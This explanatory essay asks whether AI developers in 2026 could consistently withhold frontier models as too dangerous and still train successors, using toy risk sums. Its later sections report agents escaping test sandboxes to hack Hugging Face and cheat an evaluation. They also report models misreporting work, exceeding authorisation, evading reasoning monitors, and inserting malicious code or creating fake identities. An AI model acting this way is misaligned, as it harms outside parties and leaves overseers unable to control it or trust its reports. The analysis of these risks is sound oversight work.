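# Training Beyond a Model Judged Too Dangerous to Release

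## What happens to a model after its developer decides not to release it?

A frontier AI model is a language model near the limit of what anyone can currently build. It writes text and code and, with access to tools, carries out long tasks on a computer. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each finished frontier models and decided not to release them to the general public. In some cases the company feared that people would use the model to break into computer systems. In another, the model too often went beyond what its users had authorised. Both companies still went on building more capable models. This raises the questions of whether it is consistent to call a model unfit for release and then build a stronger one, and whether anyone can do so safely.

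GPT-2, a text generator, is a small precedent. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse, released it that November, and followed it with the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. But GPT-2 could do little more than continue a passage of text. The models of 2026 write their developers' software and run experiments on their developers' machines, so what they do while the public has no access to them matters much more.

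### From pretraining to general release

Developers begin a model with pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next piece of a very large body of text and code. In Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, an interview from December 2024, co-host Dean Ball put the scale at trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has no settled way of behaving. Everything developers do afterwards to make it useful is called post-training, and Ball complained that they keep most of the details secret.

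Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that matters most here. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another model, scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the process repeats. Many of these tasks require tools, so the model runs code inside a sandbox, an environment that engineers have closed off from other systems. A model in RL is therefore acting on computers well before any customer sees it. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had long regarded frontier RL runs and internal use as its highest-risk workloads, because both can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

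The developer tests the model's capabilities and behavior during and after training, sometimes with outside bodies. The UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, both examined one of Anthropic's recent models before launch, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

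The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's staff use the model in their work to write the company's code, produce training data and run research. A restricted release gives access to selected outside organisations. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays.

These stages overlap a lot in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to an unreleased model built to work unattended for very long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained it further, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Internal deployment served as a test, and OpenAI argued that it has to, because test conditions never quite match real use.

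A decision not to release a model rules out only general release. The developer can still train the model further, study it, use it to work on the company's own software, and give selected customers access. Unless the developer says otherwise, readers can reasonably assume it is doing at least some of this.

### How a withheld model leads to the next one

A withheld model is a finished or nearly finished model that its developer has decided not to offer to the general public. A successor is a more capable model, which a developer can produce in three ways.

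The quickest way to train a successor is to keep the base model and do more RL on it. The developer has already paid for pretraining, and the new model starts with everything the base has learned, good and bad. The developer can also start a new pretraining run with more data or a larger network. None of the old weights carry over then, but the training methods and tests probably do.

The remaining route is to have the withheld model help by writing the training software, generating practice problems, checking results or grading another model's work. The value of this help depends partly on how much supervision it needs. At OpenAI, agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) now do some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But people had to intervene at least once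 in more than half of the tasks the agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours.

A developer can combine these. A new base model may share no weights with the withheld model but still get much of its code and data from it.

### Misuse and misalignment

Developers have given two kinds of safety reasons for withholding a model, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, such as a criminal who has it write an attack on a hospital's network. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends, such as by continuing a task beyond what the user allowed.

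Withholding a model from the public keeps it away from most of the people who might misuse it, but does nothing to stop the model from overstepping its instructions while working for the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists unauthorised action by the model as a danger in internal development as well as after release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model through a leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a draft blog post in which Anthropic said it had finished training the model and described it as by far the most powerful it had developed. The company confirmed that the model existed, called it a "step change", and said a small group of early-access customers was testing it. Anthropic added that it was being deliberate about how to release the model because of its capabilities.

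At the start of April, Anthropic introduced Mythos through Project Glasswing. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that selected partners, including Apple and Nvidia, could use it to harden their software against AI-assisted attacks. Ordinary Claude customers had no access. This is a clear case of withholding a model to prevent misuse, because a model that finds security flaws for Apple's engineers could find the same flaws for a thief, and the arrangement was meant to give the engineers a head start.

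Anthropic wrote in its April risk assessment that Mythos Preview was in heavy use inside the company for coding, data generation and other agentic work. "Data generation" probably includes producing material to train other models, though Anthropic did not say so in its summary of how it used the model. If so, Mythos Preview was contributing to its successors in the same weeks that the company judged it unsuitable for public release.

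Anthropic relaxed the restriction on 9 June, when it released two products built on the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Fable 5, software intercepts certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (the training of another model on Claude's output) and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that cannot complete the riskiest ones. Anthropic told customers that this would happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that it had deliberately made the filters strict enough to block some harmless requests.

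*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) presented Fable 5 as a model that Anthropic had at first deemed too dangerous to release. That fairly describes its level of capability, but it is less clear that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are strictly the same model. The term "Mythos-class" places them on the same tier but does not specify whether Fable 5 came from more training on the same base or from something newer.

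Anthropic has kept the same division since June. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, again share one underlying model. To use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards, organisations must either apply through a verification programme or use it inside Anthropic's code-scanning product. The restricted model has become more capable. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's test on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Fable 5.2, the version for ordinary customers, blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, according to Anthropic's own early testing. The company says the safeguards are no less robust than before.

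The public, then, uses the model every day but cannot get certain answers from it. This works only because the danger is misuse, and a filter can sort requests by topic. It is much harder to see how a developer could filter the misalignment out of a misaligned model and sell it, since the misalignment may show up during any long task.

### Anthropic's "Model 2"

Anthropic disclosed a second unreleased model on 14 August, in a 186-page Risk Report on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic called the model "Model 2", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) described it as more capable than Mythos 5.

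Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Model 2 noticeably improved performance on many internal tasks, though by less than the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos had earlier in the year. Anthropic had no plans at the time to release Model 2 externally.

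Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates without ever meaning to release them, though some of the coverage invites readers to group it with models withheld as too dangerous. There is no particular reason to doubt Anthropic's explanation. It makes the case more important in one respect, because it suggests that strong models in heavy internal use with no public counterpart are a normal part of development. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

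Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) credited the company with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

Model 2 already has successors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what Anthropic calls Model 3, and METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one customers received. By then there was also a Model 4, which Mowshowitz judges reasonably close to Model 3 in ability. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 refers to Model 4. It is not public whether code or data produced by Model 2 went into either successor, but Model 2 was used so heavily to write code and generate data that it is hard to believe none did.

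### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's internal safety policy. From that day, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for RL training and evaluations.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. It said that, given suitable tools, the model could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. This was the first model the company had given this rating. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it now considered the safeguards sufficient and would release the model soon.

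OpenAI started the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers over the following days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. A week later, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* advertised the model as available to developers and in ChatGPT Work and Codex, the company's programming tool. The first customers got access 27 days after the first formal doubt about the model.

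OpenAI held back Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities from general release. A small group of testers would get them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, the company trained the model to refuse such work. In OpenAI's tests, in which the tester tries to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI added further filters and monitoring.

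Astra as a whole was therefore delayed more than withheld, and only one of its abilities remained restricted. It still belongs with Mythos Preview, because in both cases the developer addressed misuse by giving some customers more access than others, without making the model less capable.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On Monday 28 September it announced that it would not. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its scope and authorisation, or in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain said that a model that gives up less easily when it meets an obstacle is more useful,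 and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better in this respect than earlier models, but that such a model is also more likely to push on where it should stop and ask.

In this case, OpenAI withheld the model because of misalignment and did not give it to a group of trusted customers instead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, played down the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Jain's statement was also about what users would receive, and did not address whether OpenAI's staff would keep working with the model.

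OpenAI hoped to do additional RL runs on the same base model to create future generations of GPT-6, the Wall Street Journal's Maxwell Zeff reported in a passage quoted by thezvi. The plan makes sense if the unreleased model's faults came from the later stages of training, or if more training can remove them wherever they came from. OpenAI did not say publicly which of these it believed.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation ("nearly two months" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It was probably built from GPT-6.1 Astra's base, but this is unconfirmed. The stated plan suggests this, and seven weeks is very little time to pretrain a frontier model from scratch, train it further and test it. But OpenAI might have had another base ready from earlier in the year, which would fit the dates equally well. OpenAI's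 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* covers performance and price and does not identify the base.

The evidence for releasing the new model was mixed, judging by the passages from OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a launch) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that it had become easier to persuade to comply with high-risk requests, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

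OpenAI countered this with stronger safeguards. It widened monitoring for misaligned actions, tightened containment in internal training and testing, and gave a smaller group of approved users access to the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals, under the name Daybreak Red. Outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model's capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model released by OpenAI that the company had rated "High" for its ability to improve AI systems.

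OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly over how the model reported its own work to the user, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still somewhat worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure. OpenAI's comparisons in these passages are with GPT-6 Astra, the last released model, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. The improvement may well have been large. Mowshowitz takes a harsher view. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so he takes similar scores as a sign that the newer model is worse.

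### The pauses in training

Deciding not to release a model is separate from deciding to stop training models. OpenAI stopped training models several times in 2026, after incidents in which its agents acted outside their limits.

The earliest of these halts was to internal deployment of the long-running model described in OpenAI's July account. Staff lost access for a time, then regained it under monitoring. OpenAI did not say how long the interruption lasted, but by 20 July access had been back for several weeks.

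Also on 20 July, the company shut down the container service it used for training, which runs each task in its own isolated environment. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly". Engineers then went through the remaining workloads one by one, and a significant number were still off on 18 August. The company gave priority to safety and alignment research in moving work to the new, more secure environments.

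The pause that received the most attention came during this period, when OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of the training for Astra. The pause was narrower than many headlines implied. OpenAI said in a newsletter that week that it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products. It made the same point about research in a September post, and some research had resumed under stricter conditions. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

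The September pause was shorter and broader. After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-using operation for its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was neither involved in the incident nor paused, so the cancelled release and the pause were separate decisions, made within days of each other. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, though the company did not announce this until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and barred internet access. The public evidence that it was safe to resume consists largely of OpenAI's own description of this work.

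Anthropic in August was "not slowing development broadly", as Axios put it. The wording leaves room for narrower holds on particular kinds of training.

| Model or activity | Reason | What stopped | What continued | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Misuse | General release, from early April | Heavy internal use; access for Glasswing partners | Fable 5 for the public on 9 June, after about two months; less guarded versions still under restriction in November |
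| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Exploratory, not intended for release | No general release; disclosure on 14 August | Heavy internal use | Variant of Model 3 on sale in November; Model 4 inside the company |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Misuse, and a need for stronger controls | Parts of development and release, over several weeks | Some training and testing under stricter controls | Rollout from 3 September, 27 days after the first formal doubt; advanced cyber features for approved users only |
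| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Misalignment | October release, cancelled on 28 September | Plan for more RL on the same base | GPT-6.2 Astra after 50 days |
| Long-running model (OpenAI) | Unwanted behaviour in internal use | Internal deployment, for an unstated period before July | Work on new tests and safeguards | Limited internal access again |
| Research workloads with code or internet tools (OpenAI) | Security incident | Frontier models in research clusters, from July | Customer products; other research | Return case by case; many still off on 18 August |
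| RL on latest models for deployment (OpenAI) | Same incident | Two weeks in the summer | Other research and training | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
| Largest planned RL run (OpenAI) | Same incident, and Astra's possible Critical rating | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs | Restart of the run |
| Training, evaluation and tool use, most capable models (OpenAI) | Second incident | 20 September to 1 October, 11 days | Customer products | RL and internal use again, without internet access |

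None of these restrictions or pauses is known to have ended work on a successor. The restrictions on cybersecurity features have lasted longest, at several months, but they limit only who may use an ability that developers continue to improve. The two halts of known length did interrupt training, one for two weeks and the other for 11 days.

The hold on the largest RL run came closest to stopping a successor, because it delayed work on future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted that run six days before the first customers received the current version.

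## If a model is too dangerous to release, is it too dangerous to train further?

Calling a model too dangerous to release and then training a stronger one looks contradictory to many people. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources and found insiders at AI companies divided between those who think the problems of control are fixable and those who think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

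The argument for stopping is short:

1. The model is too dangerous to release to the public.
2. Its successor will be at least as capable.
3. Building the successor carries risk even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.
4. So whoever accepts that the model is too dangerous to release should not build the successor.

A footnote in *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, raises a closely related concern. It says that a model whose use would pose unacceptable risk, inside or outside the company, "might also be too dangerous to train", because once the model exists, it could escape from the company's computers or persuade people to deploy it.

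### Where people get off

Some people reject the argument because they don't believe the model is too dangerous to release. The same essay says that Claude Mythos Preview posed no significant risk of global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training.

Few people dispute that the successor will be at least as capable, which is almost true by definition. A developer could try to leave out the dangerous skill, but that is difficult when the skill is finding flaws in software and customers are paying for a model that programs well.

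The developers also accept that building the successor carries risk. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that, for the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, in case the model damaged internal systems. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers have also warned about the risks of internal testing and use.

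The developers deny the last step, and as written it doesn't follow. The premises establish only that building the successor carries some risk, which isn't enough to make it too dangerous. The argument needs a further premise, that building a more capable model is at least as dangerous as releasing the present one.

The main reply to the argument is that this further premise is often false. A hospital can reasonably stock morphine that a supermarket should not sell, because the drug's danger depends a lot on who can get it. A model's danger likewise depends on who can access it, what it tends to do and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as two configurations of one new model, differed only in their safeguards and users.

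Morphine doesn't do anything by itself, though, so the comparison is much better for misuse than for misalignment.

### Adding up the routes to harm

A rough way to compare releasing a model with training on is to write the risk of each action as a sum over the routes by which harm could come:

risk = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + (p₃ × d₃) + (p₄ × d₄)

Here p is the probability of harm by a given route if the developer takes the action, and d is the damage if that harm happens. A one in five chance of damage of 50 and a one in a hundred chance of damage of 1,000 both score 10.

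People outside the company can misuse the model. Release opens this route widest, and keeping the model inside nearly closes it.

Someone can also steal the weights and run the model without the developer's filters, which would largely undo the decision to withhold it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Mythos Preview, points out that a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would make theft easier, because the server might have weaker security.

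A model could also cause harm through its own actions. Anthropic splits the probability of this into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a model made such an attempt once in 1,000 long tasks (an invented figure) and the company's safeguards stopped nine attempts in ten, harm would follow once in 10,000 tasks. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, while monitoring and security make them less likely to succeed.

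Finally, the model might corrupt later models' training data, leave weaknesses in code for them to exploit, or distort the safety research meant to keep them in check. Even without any bad act, a successor trained on large amounts of the model's output often picks up its tendencies. Anthropic distinguishes this from deliberate poisoning, but both count toward the sum.

The damage from this last route is very hard to quantify, since much of it consists of making a later disaster more likely. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats it as the most important route once AI does most of the research. At that point, the AI that builds a successor strongly influences the successor's goals, and it is probably too late to intervene by the time the public gets access.

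Anthropic used a similar sum in its August Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the sum was true but called it an accounting identity that he didn't know how to calculate or use. He also objected to the list of routes, which had grown to eight by then. Arguing carefully against eight known dangers shows little about one the company hasn't thought of. Both objections seem right, and they are good reasons not to treat any total as a measurement. The sum is still useful for identifying which quantities people disagree about.

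### Two worked examples

Suppose the highest acceptable total is 6. The scores in the table are invented. To keep the sums short, the model's own actions and its effects on later models share one score. "Release" means offering the model to the public and stopping there, and "train on" means keeping it inside the company while building a successor.

| Route to harm | Withheld over misuse: release | Withheld over misuse: train on | Withheld over misalignment: release | Withheld over misalignment: train on |
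|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside misuse | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Theft of the weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Own actions and effects on later models | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

For the model withheld over misuse, release scores 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, twice the limit. Misuse by outsiders accounts for 10 of those points, and that score falls to 0 when outsiders have no access. The score for theft rises from 1 to 2 because further training produces a stronger set of weights to steal. The score for the model's own actions and its effects on later models rises from 1 to 3 because the model now works on its successor. Further training therefore scores 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, which is within the limit. The inference fails because the developer can accept all three premises and still build the successor.

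Mythos Preview looked a lot like this in April. Anthropic withheld it mainly out of concern about misuse, but said it was, by essentially all available measures, the best-aligned model the company had trained.

But the estimate of 5 is only just below the limit of 6. If the successor's weights were attractive enough to raise the theft score from 2 to 4, the total would be 7 and the developer would have to stop. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, recommend thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. With a margin of 2, the developer could accept no estimate above 4, so an estimate of 5 would also require it to stop.

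The example also leaves out risk that the developer has only postponed. Companies build successors mostly to sell them, so some of the misuse may come later. Suppose the successor might go on sale with safeguards that fail, and that the misuse would then be as bad as the 10 points in the table. A one in ten chance of this adds 1 point, which uses up the whole allowance. If the successor could do 15 points of damage instead, a one in fifteen chance would be enough to use it up.

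Delaying a release can reduce harm as well as postpone it, because defenders can use the time to repair their software, as Project Glasswing was meant to let them do. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay helps against misuse in the near term. It argues that the effect is unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful in the long run, partly because society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in the AI capabilities available to everyone.

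A rival might also release an equally capable model. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* expected Anthropic's competitors to reach similar hacking ability sooner or later. Harm from a rival's model counts toward the developer's total for further training only if that training hastened the rival's model. But the prospect of that harm weakens the case against release. If a rival would soon cause 8 of the 10 points of misuse anyway, releasing adds only 2, the total falls to 4, and the model is no longer too dangerous to release.

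Anthropic distinguishes "marginal" risk, the harm a developer adds to what others already impose, from "absolute" risk, the level the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. Measured by absolute risk, release still scores 12. A developer can reasonably use either measure, but it shouldn't use absolute risk to justify withholding a model and then marginal risk to justify further training.

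For the model withheld over misalignment, release scores 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 and further training scores 0 + 2 + 7 = 9. Keeping the model from the public does little good, because most of the danger comes from the model itself. The largest score is higher for further training because the model may have access to internal code and its successor's training data inside the company. Both totals are over the limit, so anyone who thinks this model is too dangerous to release should not train it further either.

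Still, the developer has to do both calculations. Further training is unacceptable because 9 is more than 6, and the 8 for release doesn't determine this. A model that sometimes misreports its work could do much more damage among millions of customers who trust its reports than among a few engineers who check everything. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this kind of fault. OpenAI's plan to do more RL on the same base could therefore have been acceptable, depending on how closely its engineers were watching and on the seriousness of the model's other fault, a tendency to exceed its authorisation.

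In the example, the developer needs to cut the total by at least 3 points to make further training acceptable. Controls that halved the score of 7 would bring the total to 5.5. Training that removed the fault before adding any capability might also lower the total enough, if such training works. Starting from a new base, without using the withheld model, could also reduce what the successor inherits, though the same training methods might produce the same fault again. Deferred risk raises the total, since a successor that keeps the fault and goes on sale exposes many more users to it.

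### When the next model can't be released either

A developer that withholds a model usually hopes to release the next one. Suppose that capability and safeguards could be measured on a single scale, and that a model is fit for release only when its safeguards at least match its capability. Three successive generations have capabilities of 10, 14 and 18 and safeguards of 9, 11 and 13. Safeguards improve each time, but the shortfall grows from 1 to 3 to 5, so neither successor is fit for release.

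Anthropic made a version of this argument about its own work. Mythos Preview seemed to be its best-aligned model, but the company rated it a higher risk than any earlier one because it was so much more capable. Anthropic concluded that it would have to improve its safeguards faster as capabilities rose, not just maintain them. In the system card, it added that without further progress its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic misaligned action in much more advanced systems. Axios reported that by August Anthropic had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This is one step on a coarse scale, but it is in the direction one would expect from the argument.

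The shortfall closes if safeguards gain more in each generation than capability does. In the example, capability gains 4 and safeguards gain 2. If safeguards gained 5 instead, they would reach 9, 14 and 19, and the developer could release the second model. A gain of 4 would leave the shortfall at 1 in every generation. If safeguards gain g per generation, capability gains c, and g is larger than c, a starting shortfall of s closes after s ÷ (g − c) generations, rounded up.

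The outcome depends heavily on the time between generations. Suppose safeguards improve by half a point a month, whatever the company is training. They gain 2 points, as in the example, if a new generation arrives every four months, and 5 points if one arrives every ten. The break-even interval is eight months, so a developer could close the shortfall by slowing down, without a breakthrough in safety research.

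The current pressure is towards shorter gaps. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* describes the concern that AI will speed up the creation of its successors and leave researchers less time to evaluate them and build safeguards. It reports that the daily code output of Anthropic's engineers rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of that speed presumably goes into safety work too, so the rate of half a point a month is unlikely to stay fixed, but safeguards may not speed up as much as capability does.

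The record so far is mixed. Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra show that a withheld model can have a releasable successor. The evidence is stronger for misuse, where filters can provide much of the protection, than for misalignment. A developer can also appear to close a shortfall in safeguards by requiring weaker ones.

According to Mills, the companies have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use only. But a developer that never released anything would still eventually have to stop training, unless its internal safeguards kept up with the risk. In the misuse example, continuing to train scored 5. If each generation added 1 point to the risk inside the company, the next would be at the limit and the one after that would be over it.

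### Hypocrisy and danger

Critics tend to accuse the developer of both hypocrisy and putting people in danger, but the two accusations need separate tests.

The test for hypocrisy is whether a developer acts on its own risk estimates and its own limit. A developer with a limit of 6 that estimates the risk at 12 for release and 5 for further training is consistent if it withholds the model and keeps training. If it estimates 8 for release and 9 for further training, it would be inconsistent if it kept training anyway or raised its limit to 9 after seeing the estimates.

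Some critics suspect that the company never believed in the danger. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises the worry that calling a model too dangerous to release is "great marketing". The suspicion has some basis. Mint pointed out that Anthropic built Mythos, ran the tests and stood to gain from its reputation, and that it would eventually charge Glasswing participants five times the price of the previous model. But the same article took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the project. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. And if the danger was mostly marketing, training the successor is probably safer than the critics fear, so accusing the company of exaggerating the danger weakens the accusation that further training is too dangerous.

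A developer can also pass the test for hypocrisy and still badly misjudge the risk. If it sincerely rates the risk of further training at 5 when the true figure is 9, the public is in as much danger as if it had lied. thezvi gives some grounds for suspecting this kind of error. He found several places where Anthropic conceded a version of his objections but did not change its conclusions. He also doubted that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, because the company had discovered only in a retrospective review that models under evaluation had open internet access.

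Newman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and note that food and drug manufacturers don't have that privilege. Their argument applies to the limit of 6 as much as to the scores. People who would suffer much of the damage and receive little of the revenue might well choose a lower limit.

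## What harm can a model do before it is released?

A developer that withholds a model and keeps training is betting that the dangers inside the company are small. Until 2026, most writing about those dangers was argument, but for some of them the arguments can now be checked against a record of what has happened.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) was an early argument that testing models just before public release is not enough. Developers' safety policies at the time centred on such tests, much as regulators require crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. That approach makes sense when the main danger is to the customer. METR thought powerful AI was closer to dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where possession alone can put outsiders at risk, so society demands strong security long before anyone uses them. METR still considered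 tests before release necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before their own staff used a model widely.

Three months later, Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which it called the first report of its kind on internal deployment. The report concentrated on two dangers. A company might lose control of a misaligned model it was using for its own AI research, or it might accumulate power that nobody outside the company could see or restrain.

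### Theft of the weights

Besides running a stolen model without its filters, a thief might take the developer's research secrets and build a similar one.

METR pointed out that the risk of weight theft is harder to undo than the others. A developer can end misuse by customers by closing public access, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use. But if it stops training, the weights remain on its machines and are still worth stealing. Deleting them would solve the problem, though a company that has just paid for a frontier model is unlikely to do that. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their existing weights before building a more powerful model.

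Secrecy helps a little here, as METR conceded, because thieves are less likely to try to steal a model they have never heard of. A developer can't rely on secrecy for long, as the leak about Claude Mythos showed.

No outsider stole weights in any of the 2026 incidents below, so on this record only argument supports the danger of such theft. The closest thing to evidence is California's allegation, reported in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. A thief with that kind of access might well be able to reach the weights, though California has not accused the agents of taking any in the coverage of its lawsuit.

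### Agents that left their test environments

The best-documented harm is to outside computer systems. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR, which investigated afterwards, counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Hugging Face's investigators recovered some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and found that the activity inside its systems lasted about two and a half days.

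The known damage was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the kind of test they were taking, and reported no effect on other customers' material. In a statement quoted by City & State Pennsylvania (2026), OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had looked for information they could use to "cheat the evaluation".

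The main model involved was an internal research model that the public could not use, but that did not protect Hugging Face. The behaviour also began before July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May.

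Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It found the breaches by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is a low rate, about one incident per 47,000 runs, but the breaches had happened earlier in the year and nobody had noticed them at the time.

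The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also recorded 19 unauthorized actions when it tested AI models. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project.

Some of OpenAI's other incidents affected people who had no part in AI testing. Its agents accessed non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site, and the company took 84 days to notify the agency responsible. They also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that agents interacted with several US government websites too, though OpenAI told the public that it did not consider any of this a breach.

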